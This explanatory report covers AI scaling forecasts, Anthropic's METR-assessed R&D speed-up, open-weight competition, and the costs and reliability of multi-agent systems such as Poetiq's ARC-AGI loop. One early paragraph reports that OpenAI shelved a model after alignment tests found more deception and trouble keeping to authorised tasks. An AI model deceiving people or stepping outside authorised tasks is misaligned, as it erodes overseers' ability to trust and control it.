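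OpenAI then changed course with GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates used about three times as much compute as GPT-4 but less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI was gaining more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from a larger base model, and that it lacked the time and chips to do the same post-training at GPT-4.5's scale before competitors moved. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. GPT-5 came out four months after GPT-4.1 and scored 12 points higher on the index, so the change worked. But a company that had planned its 2025 purchases around ever larger pre-training runs would have ordered the wrong mix of machines.

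Meta lost more time with Llama 4 Behemoth. It previewed the model in April 2025, while still training it, and said it had nearly two trillion parameters. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify releasing it. Behemoth did not come out in 2025. Meta got close to the frontier again in April 2026 with a different model, Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.4 had scored 156 a month earlier.

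A developer may decide not to sell a capable model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the delay was short and much of the research presumably carried over. No scaling law would have predicted the problem, because a model's skill and how well it follows instructions are separate matters.

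These cases probably understate how often scaling attempts fail. Companies announce the models that work, and outsiders learn about failures only when a company has already promised the model or someone leaks the story.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The largest recent forecasting error was an underestimate. Anthropic's models improved much faster in 2026 than their earlier record implied, and more computing power does not explain the change.

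For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They tracked scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, including those of unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

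According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement, perhaps 80%. A forecast made in October 2025 from compute alone, with the usual allowance for better algorithms, would have correctly predicted that the models would improve, but at only about half the actual pace.

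AI seems to help individual researchers far more than it helps the company as a whole. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. More code speeds up research only where writing code was the bottleneck, and experiments still have to wait for chips.

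There are several reasons to doubt that progress doubled in speed. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on its choices in the analysis, and the figure was only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggested that this lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make its later speed-up look larger. However, METR thought it might be underestimating the speed-up, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

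Outsiders can't settle whether AI development is accelerating, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The public evidence is more ambiguous. thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. The same post says the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Specialists who follow the field closely were therefore far off in forecasts only months ahead, and the lead time for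 a data centre is much longer than that.

The capabilities of the most advanced models are also getting harder to measure. Understanding AI reported that METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills that matter for AI research had also become harder to measure.

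AI agents may be improving more slowly at work inside companies than benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the real research tasks agents can complete are much shorter than benchmark trends predict. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam argues that benchmarks select for tidy tasks that a program can mark. Naam's data don't cover Anthropic in any detail, so they don't contradict METR's finding there, and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. A developer selling agents for messier work should probably plan on results closer to Naam's figures.

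### Will returns diminish?

Bengio and colleagues describe three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030. It could slow or level off because of data or energy shortages, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. They note that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training, although larger pre-training runs still help.

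Scaling has diminishing returns even if the scaling laws hold, because each equal reduction in error requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in spending. If spending grows more slowly after 2026, as OpenAI's plans imply, progress from scaling will slow too.

A shortage of data could cause a sharper slowdown. In the Chinchilla formula, the reducible error has two parts, one that shrinks with more parameters and one that shrinks with more training text. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the part that depends on text is about two thirds of the total. A developer that ran out of good text at that point could not reduce that part by adding parameters. Frontier models now train on far more than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, and developers generate a lot of their own training data, but generating it also takes compute.

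Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Developers could at first increase its compute very quickly because it was a tiny share of the total. If it starts at 5% and grows tenfold a year while total training compute grows fourfold, its share rises to about 12% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. After that, it can grow no faster than the total. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons had been doubling every three and a half months, twice as fast as the older trend, and sketched a path on which the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's evidence from Anthropic points the other way so far, though it covers only one company.

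A common argument is that each method has its own scaling curve, and developers keep finding new methods. A better algorithm has the same effect as more compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with just over a quarter of the compute, because of three years of better methods. Reasoning models arrived just as GPT-4.5 made larger pre-training runs look like poor value. If AI systems now do part of the research, the next method may arrive sooner. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would block further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

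Both arguments can be right, because progress can continue while every individual method runs into limits. This is a problem for someone financing a data centre, because the formulas describe improvement along a known curve but don't predict when the next curve will start. Over the past two years, new methods have improved the best models at least as much as bigger training runs have.

### From skill to revenue

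A higher benchmark score doesn't reliably bring in more revenue. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, about a point above Opus 4.6, yet it was one of the unpopular models that thezvi blames for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Anthropic's more powerful Fable model was held back instead by how it retains customers' data, which the company discusses in its share-sale filing. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. According to Epoch AI, however, it trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so coding customers had reason to ignore the overall ranking.

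Revenue growth has also been far less steady than compute growth. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Most of that acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year and became a larger share of the total. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed the company's projection for 2028 more than a year early, so a lender who relied on that projection would have made the safer mistake of underestimating revenue.

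### How long a lead lasts

A developer earns back its spending only while customers can't get the same thing elsewhere for less. The most direct threat comes from open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download and run. When a good one appears, cloud companies can compete to serve it at little more than the cost of the chips.

In Epoch AI's May 2026 measure of general ability, the latest available, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly from the October 2025 estimate of three months and 7 points. The lead looks larger in points than in months, because GPT-5.5 also beat GPT-5 by about 8 points but came out more than eight months after it.

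More recent figures cover narrower skills. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. These tests are too different from the general index to show that the gap is widening. Four to seven months is a fair summary of the lead, which is much shorter than the seven to ten years over which Anthropic must pay for its cloud computing agreements.

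Open models are also getting good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. Anthropic's revenue still kept rising through October, so at least some customers were evidently paying for something the open models didn't offer.

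Fogelson and colleagues give a reason why this could last in some markets and not in others. One engineer might check an agent's code every few hours and want each piece to be right, while another wants to hand over the longest possible job. The first engineer's measure can't exceed 100%, so a model trained on a fixed budget eventually gets close enough, because it still benefits from better chips and algorithms. They prove that any score with an upper limit converges in this way. For well-behaved scores without a limit, such as the second engineer's, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and time horizons grow much faster than that.

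The two engineers would see very different gaps between the same pair of models. Suppose a leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and a follower's fourfold, both models start by failing 10% of short tasks, and failures fall with compute at the Chinchilla rate. The last column gives the chance of finishing a job of 100 such tasks without a failure.

| | Short tasks failed | Long jobs completed |
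|---|---|---|
| After 5 years, follower | 3.4% | 3% |
| After 5 years, leader | 1.5% | 23% |
| After 10 years, follower | 1.2% | 30% |
| After 10 years, leader | 0.2% | 80% |

The leader's advantage on short tasks shrinks from about two percentage points to one, which few customers would pay much for, but its advantage on long jobs grows from 20 points to 50. The growth rates are invented and real agents can recover from mistakes, so only the pattern matters. Performance on long jobs also has a ceiling, so the follower would eventually catch up there too, but by then customers would presumably want even longer jobs done.

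Whether a lead of a few months is long enough to recover development costs depends on how much the developer earns during it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded the cost of serving paying customers by about $9.3 billion every four months. It used at least $4 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the same length of time. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by only about $1.8 billion every four months, while it spent $6.4 billion on research and development, including salaries and stock.

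However, Anthropic's margin is sensitive to price. If competition from open models had forced it to halve its prices in the first half of 2026, and it had won no extra business, its revenue would have been about $8.1 billion. Serving those customers cost $2.4 billion, so $5.8 billion would have been left, slightly less than it spent on research compute alone.

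## What does a multi-component system cost to build and run?

Companies that build on a rented model help pay for that model's development through their usage fees. They build the orchestration layer once, which can cost very little compared with a training run. But they pay for model calls on every task, so their running costs grow with the number of customers.

The price of each model call also helps pay for the supplier's development work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving paying customers and at least 36 cents on training, research and internal use. The proportions vary a good deal between suppliers. OpenAI spent about 61 cents of each dollar on serving customers in the first quarter, which left less for research.

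### Poetiq's refinement loop

Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer, founded the start-up Poetiq in June 2025. It became known for its score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize organisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Poetiq's harness runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes a rule, written as a short program, and the harness runs the program on the puzzle's worked examples, whose answers are known. If the output is wrong, the model gets the errors back and revises the program. A step that TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) calls self-auditing ends the loop once the answer looks good enough.

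Poetiq built most of this harness with its main product, a "meta-system" that takes a few hundred examples of a problem and generates the prompts, code and strategy for solving it. Fischer told Light Cone (2026), a podcast from Poetiq investor Y Combinator, that one of the examples in the generated prompts was wrong and the team left it in.

The company announced its ARC-AGI-2 results in November 2025, five months after its founding, with a team of about six. Six people working for half a year is three person-years. That would cost about $1 million at $330,000 a year each, the median pay package Cottier and colleagues assumed for AI researchers, or $3 million at $1 million a year each. Testing adds model fees of about $31 a puzzle for the loop, or about $3,720 for one pass over the 120 puzzles in the verification set, so a hundred passes would cost less than $400,000.

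In January, Poetiq (2026) announced $45.8 million of seed funding. ARC Prize had verified Poetiq's score the month before, so its investors could see a working system before they paid, unlike lenders who finance a data centre.

Poetiq's later work may have been cheaper still. Fischer told Light Cone that optimising a system for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, cost less than $100,000. That figure presumably excludes salaries and the cost of answering the questions.

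A single person can also build such a system. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one that the independent researcher Johan Land built over several months in late 2025, with AI tools helping on both the code and the design. It scored higher than Poetiq's. Both examples are subject to survivorship bias, though, because outsiders rarely hear about the harnesses that didn't top a leaderboard. Baluja and Fischer also had about 30 years of combined experience at Google.

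### The price of each extra answer

ARC Prize (2025) verified that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, solved 31% of the puzzles on its own at $0.81 per puzzle attempted, and 54% inside Poetiq's loop at $31 per puzzle attempted. For every 100 puzzles, the loop solves 23 more and costs $3,019 more, or about $131 per additional puzzle solved. The table adds Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower and more expensive reasoning system, and the panel of people who tried the puzzles. The last column divides the cost per puzzle attempted by the share solved.

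| Solver | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77 | $171 |
| Human panel | 100% | $17 | $17 |

Poetiq's system beat Google's more expensive system at well under half the price, a comparison the company likes to make. Human solvers cost less than either system. The 100% human score means that at least two people on a panel of about 400 solved each puzzle, so it overstates how well any one person would do.

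TechTalks also reports that Poetiq's system makes fewer than two requests per puzzle on average. That is hard to reconcile with a cost 38 times the base model's, unless the requests were very long or the average is for one of Poetiq's cheaper configurations.

A company might pay $131 for a bug fix that takes an engineer a day, though nobody would pay that for the answer to a puzzle. But the cost rises steeply with the number of attempts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the easier ARC-AGI-1 with six attempts at each puzzle, at $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle. Dividing the extra cost by the increase in the share of puzzles solved, as before, gives about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

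A cheaper base model lowers the cost. Imbue (2026), an AI company, put a similar loop around Gemini 3 Flash and raised its score from 34.0% to 61.4% at $2.42 a puzzle. Flash alone costs about 23 cents a puzzle on the official leaderboard, so each additional solved puzzle cost roughly $8. That is a sixteenth of Poetiq's figure from about three months earlier, though the two companies may not have tested on the same puzzles.

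### When running costs catch up with a training run

Poetiq's loop adds about $30 to the cost of each puzzle, so the extra spending would equal a $1 billion training run after about 33 million puzzles. In Noam Brown's comparison, the break-even point was 64 billion queries, mainly because the extra reasoning cost 14 cents per query.

The loop's true break-even is probably well above 33 million puzzles. At Denain and Wu's ratios of research compute to final runs, a $1 billion run implies $4.4 billion to $10.4 billion of research compute, which equals the loop's extra cost on 146 million to 344 million puzzles. The larger model also costs money to run. GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched Poetiq's score within weeks, cost $15.72 a puzzle, according to Land. Replacing the loop with a model at that price would save only half the loop's extra cost per puzzle, which would double the break-even.

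Other omitted factors favour training. Training a better model can improve many kinds of work at once, whereas each refinement harness that ARC Prize had seen by the end of 2025 suited one domain. A company with twenty kinds of work might need twenty harnesses, each with its own way of checking answers.

More fundamentally, the calculation treats the loop and the training run as alternatives, but Poetiq's loop depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already trained. It is fairer to say that the loop provides some of the benefit of the next model early, at a high price per task. For a company with a few thousand valuable tasks, the loop is clearly the better deal. A company with a million tasks a month would take almost three years to spend the billion dollars on the loop, and it could switch to something cheaper at any point, whereas a company that trains a model has already spent the money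 by the time the run is over.

### Why teams of agents use so many tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans how to answer a research question and sends several other agents to search at the same time. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. At the same price per token, if a chat costs one cent, ten million chats would cost $100,000 and ten million questions to a multi-agent system would cost about $1.5 million.

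Token counts only roughly predict dollar cost. Anthropic's test system used an expensive model, Claude Opus 4, as the lead and the cheaper Sonnet 4 for the searchers, so its cost multiple was probably below 15. Token use also varies widely around the average. Anthropic's instructions allow one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, but two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each, or 20 to 60 calls in total, for a comparison. Anthropic added these limits because early versions sometimes launched 50 agents for a simple question.

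Much of the extra token use contributes to the system's performance. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of finding obscure information online. But upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did, so a developer can spend heavily on orchestration for a gain that the next model brings anyway.

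Some of the extra use really is overhead, and repeated context is usually the largest part of it. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send the instructions, the tool descriptions and the history of the job each time. Suppose an agent makes n calls, with F tokens of fixed text in each and a history that grows by h tokens per call:

> input tokens = n × F + h × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

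*Multi-Agent Cost Compounding* (Shah, 2026) cites practitioners' estimates that tool descriptions alone take 10,000 to 60,000 tokens per turn in typical set-ups that connect several tool servers. Shah's employer, Augment Code, sells orchestration software, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. Even at the low end, with F at 10,000 and h at 1,000, a job of 20 calls uses 390,000 input tokens and a job of 40 calls uses 1.18 million, about three times as many.

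Splitting the longer job between two agents can therefore save money. Each agent carries only its own history, so together they use 780,000 tokens, a third less than a single agent would. If the halves aren't independent and the agents have to keep explaining things to each other, the extra messages cancel the saving.

Retries add to the bill because retrying a step late in a job means resending everything that came before it. Outages at the model supplier also cause retries. In Land's public test, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded, and most of the failures came from rate limits, timeouts and server errors. Many of the failures presumably cost nothing, since a rate limit rejects a request before the model starts work. Land still thinks unreliable service probably explains why the official test cost $38.99 a puzzle while his own cost $19.69.

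The cost of checking depends on how the developer does it. Land's three judges, each a copy of GPT-5.2 that read all the proposed answers side by side, accounted for 13% of the spending. Shah cites a study of financial documents in which agents that checked and corrected their own work were the most accurate but cost about 2.3 times as much as a simple sequence of steps. The running cost also excludes the work of building a checker, which ARC Prize describes as relatively expensive and specialised. Most office work lacks the worked examples that ARC puzzles provide to test against.

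### How developers cut the bill

Caching lowers the cost of repeated context. The supplier stores text it has already processed and charges less when the same text arrives again. Shah puts the usual discount at 50% to 90%, and Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal input price for cached text. At that rate, the 40-call job above falls from 1.18 million tokens to the equivalent of about 162,000, a saving of 86%. The real saving is smaller, because the model's output gets no discount and some suppliers charge for storing the text. Caching also usually requires the start of each request to stay exactly the same, so changing the instructions can eliminate the saving.

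Routing sends easy requests to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much per request and handles 80% of requests, the bill is 72% lower than if the expensive model handled everything. If a quarter of the cheap model's answers are wrong and those requests have to be rerun on the expensive model, the saving drops to 52%, assuming every wrong answer is caught.

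Routing saves the most when hard requests are rare, and in the ARC figures they are common. If Gemini 3 Pro tried every puzzle first and Poetiq's loop took over only the 69% it failed, the average cost per puzzle would fall from $31 to about $22, a modest saving.

A system can also save money by stopping work on a task early. SiliconANGLE's *Poetiq nabs $45.8M in seed funding for its LLM-enhancing ‘meta-system’* (2026) reports that Poetiq's software reduces costs by ending its queries once the model has the information it needs. Land's system can generate 29 candidate answers from three companies' models, but it stops after eight if they agree strongly enough. It stopped early on 37 of 167 test grids and got 36 of those right. In the one it got wrong, every model had made the same wrong assumption, so more candidates of the same kind would probably not have helped.

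Land's rule skipped only 16% of the candidates the system could have generated, because most of the puzzles were hard. In official testing, the same system cost $11.40 a puzzle on the easier ARC-AGI-1, where the models' answers match more often, compared with $38.99 on the harder puzzles.

### A system in daily use

Benchmarks leave out many of the costs of keeping a product available at all hours. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) describes how Salesforce, a business software company, runs its customer-service agents and a code-review assistant. A single request can trigger three to five model calls. One model might rewrite the question for document search, another classify what the customer wants, and a third write the reply.

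Salesforce originally kept graphics chips running around the clock for these models, even overnight, when some had few users. It moved to a service that starts each model when requests arrive and shuts it down when they stop. For the code-review assistant, serving costs fell by 30% to 40%. Keeping the busiest models on dedicated chips and the rest on the pay-per-use service saved another 15% to 20%. If both savings applied to the same workload, the bill would be 40% to 52% lower.

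A summary table in the same study shows costs falling by a factor of 4.8 to 6.1, a saving of about 80%, and Prasad does not reconcile this with the 30% to 40% figure. The smaller figure is safer because the end of overnight idle charges clearly explains it. Prasad also works for the company that built the system.

Stopping idle models made the first customer after 15 minutes without traffic wait about 180 seconds, because the search model had to start before the writing model could do anything useful. Salesforce cut this wait to about 65 seconds by starting all the models as soon as a request reached any of them. It also keeps the slowest model running for products that need quick replies, which costs about a fifth as much as keeping all the models running.

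Salesforce's models answered about 722,000 calls a day and processed 136 billion tokens in March 2026, or roughly 6,000 tokens a call. At three to five calls per request, that is about 144,000 to 241,000 requests a day. Adding $30 to each request, as Poetiq's loop does to each puzzle, would cost Salesforce $4 million to $7 million a day. Loops like Poetiq's are for a small number of difficult, valuable tasks, and ordinary customer service needs a much cheaper system.

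### Engineering time after the launch

Turning a working prototype of a multi-component system into a product takes longer than building the prototype. Anthropic says that when building agents, "the last mile often becomes most of the journey". Its engineers needed only about 20 test questions to see the effect of early changes, because a single change of wording could raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. They then had to build a way to resume a job after an error, since restarting a long one is expensive, and detailed logs to find out why an agent had missed something obvious. Anthropic also runs the old and new versions of the software side by side during an update, because agents may be in the middle of a job.

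Testing becomes a running expense. One full run of Land's system costs about $2,400. Measuring what the text, image and code components each contribute would take at least three more runs, about $7,200, and a thorough study would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Land did not test the components separately. A developer that can't afford such tests will probably keep paying for components that do nothing.

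Automation may reduce the engineering time. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of interactive games. Models revised their own harness twice in each of 27 trials, and the experimenters picked whichever version did best on a few practice games. The chosen versions scored about 4.5 points higher on new games than the originals and raised the average cost from $7.57 to $9.15 a game. In 9 of the 27 trials the original harness was the best, so someone still has to pay to compare the versions.

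Large companies can spread the effort over many products. According to Prasad, Salesforce's platform lets a team replace one model in a system and compare the results without changing the others, which cut the average cycle for improving a model from two or three weeks to two or three days.

### Dependence on the supplier

Adapting a harness to a new model can be quick, but the switch can also change its running cost. TechTalks reported that Poetiq adapted its system to Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 within hours of their release. But when Poetiq put the same loop around Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy stayed about the same and the cost roughly doubled to $60 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A company selling such a service at a fixed price could lose money on every task after a switch like this.

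Suppliers can also withdraw models or restrict features that a system depends on. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before it withdrew GPT-4.5. Land designed his system to let models write code, run it and fix the errors, but the official test required OpenAI's zero-data-retention mode, which disables such tools. His system therefore ran without one of its more useful components.

Most companies that resell other developers' models are private and publish no accounts, so this example of their margins uses invented figures. Suppose a start-up charges $1.00 for a task and pays its supplier 60 cents in model fees, leaving 40 cents for engineers, sales and everything else. If the supplier raises its price by a quarter, the fees rise to 75 cents and the start-up keeps 25. If the start-up instead adds a checking step that increases token use by half, the fees rise to 90 cents at the supplier's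 original price and the start-up keeps 10.

The supplier can also be a competitor. By Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, work it sells for 60 cents costs it about 9 cents to serve. It could sell the whole product for 60 cents, undercutting the start-up by 40%, and have about 51 cents left for research. Anthropic was short of chips for much of the year, so it had little reason to use them for low-priced work, but a supplier with spare capacity might have reason to.

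The start-up can protect itself by switching model suppliers. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which is good enough for many steps in a system. Salesforce's product teams can switch to another company's model by editing a configuration file. A reseller whose customers insist on one particular model can't switch, so its supplier can charge more.

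## Do added components reliably help, and for how long?

Every step a developer adds to a system can fail. If a job has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before it and succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With twenty such steps, it succeeds about 36% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to one model working through a long task alone. Extra components help if they catch mistakes in the chain of steps instead of lengthening it.

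Suppose the developer adds a checker that spots 80% of failed steps and sends them back for one more try. If second tries also succeed 95% of the time, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time and the whole job 89%. The retries add only about 4% to the work, not counting the checks. But the second try usually comes from the same model, which may fail again for the same reason. If second tries succeed only half the time, the whole job succeeds 74% of the time.

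Passing an answer along a chain of agents can also corrupt it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models each message as a noisy channel that sometimes reverses the sender's meaning. If an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and each of ten handovers has a 5% chance of reversing the answer, the last agent has the right answer 64% of the time. With more handovers, that figure would fall towards 50%, the same as guessing. Handovers are worthwhile only when the agents contribute something new, such as a search result or a test.

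### A controlled test of agent teams

Kim and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of agent teams with single agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using five designs. This gave 260 combinations instead of 270 because Anthropic withdrew one of the models before they ran the last two benchmarks.

The simplest design used a single agent for everything. In the independent design, three agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A centralised team had a coordinator that divided the work among three agents and reviewed what they sent back, for up to five rounds. A decentralised team had three agents that debated for three rounds. A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let the agents message each other.

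Every design had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table shows the single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and the relative change in that rate under the best and worst team designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
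| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |

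Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%. A developer who chose a team design and a task at random would gain nothing on average and could lose a lot.

The agents' logs show why PlanCraft and the finance benchmark were the two extremes. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up tokens that the team needed for thinking. In the finance benchmark, one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent doing these tasks in turn ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough.

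### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues concluded that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there are fewer failures left to fix while the coordination overhead stays the same. The results in the table roughly fit this. Below 45%, the best team beat the single agent on all three benchmarks, though barely on Terminal-Bench. Above 45%, even the best team did worse than the single agent on two of three benchmarks. A poorly chosen team design could still hurt below the threshold, scoring 35% lower than the single agent on web research.

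The statistical support for this threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues imply. They fitted a regression that predicts performance from the model, the task and the team. One term measures whether adding agents helps less when a single agent already performs well. Its p-value, the chance of seeing so strong a pattern if there were no real effect, was 0.004 in the ordinary test but rose to 0.105 once they accounted for the dependence between results from the same benchmark. They cite as confirmation the term that did pass the stricter test, but it shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The 45% figure also depends on a coefficient that they could not distinguish from zero.

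Other evidence in the study is more favourable to the rule, which held in 94% of the 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, although each pairing rested on only 20 tasks. It seems a reasonable rule of thumb if 45% is treated as approximate.

### How much checking helps

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures, the most quoted in the study, are estimates from the agents' logs of how much extra computation coordination failures caused. The first can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed on 53% of the tasks.

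The difference in failed tasks is much smaller. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and centralised teams failed 53.7%, about the same as the single agent. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect on performance after Kim and colleagues controlled for the other coordination measures.

Central review still helped. Centralised teams succeeded about nine percentage points more often than independent ones, and they forgot earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the single agent. Adding more communication to central review did not help. Hybrid teams misread messages or clashed over who was doing what in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

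It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent, so if 4,800 tokens covered everything, a single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team about 110. But the study also reports that a centralised team achieved only a third as many successes per token as a single agent, with almost identical success rates. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, so the matched budget presumably left out some of the messages and repeated context. If so, the comparison favours the teams.

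### Picking a design and predicting its score

Kim and colleagues' regression picked the best of the five designs in 87% of the cases held back from fitting, compared with 54% for a version that used only the model's capability and 20% for chance. But the full regression explained only about 37% of the variation in held-out scores (R² = 0.373).

A formula only has to rank the designs correctly to help choose between them, but R² also falls when the predicted scores are too high or too low. On the finance benchmark, the five designs scored from about 35% to 63%. A formula that predicted 20 points too low for every design would still rank the centralised team first. It could be used to choose a design, but not to support a business plan that depends on how many tasks the system will complete.

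The model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents account for most of the variation in scores that the formula explains. A version with only these inputs had an R² of 0.360, and the 16 further parameters in the full version added 0.013. By AIC, a standard measure that penalises each extra parameter, the full version was the worst of the four that Kim and colleagues compared, although they describe it as the best.

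The held-out cases also came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit the formula. When tested on three newer models, using only the web-research benchmark, the formula chose the wrong design every time. It predicted that a hybrid team would succeed on 56% of tasks with each model.

| Model | Single agent | Hybrid team (the formula's choice) | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 39% | 48% |
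| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48% |

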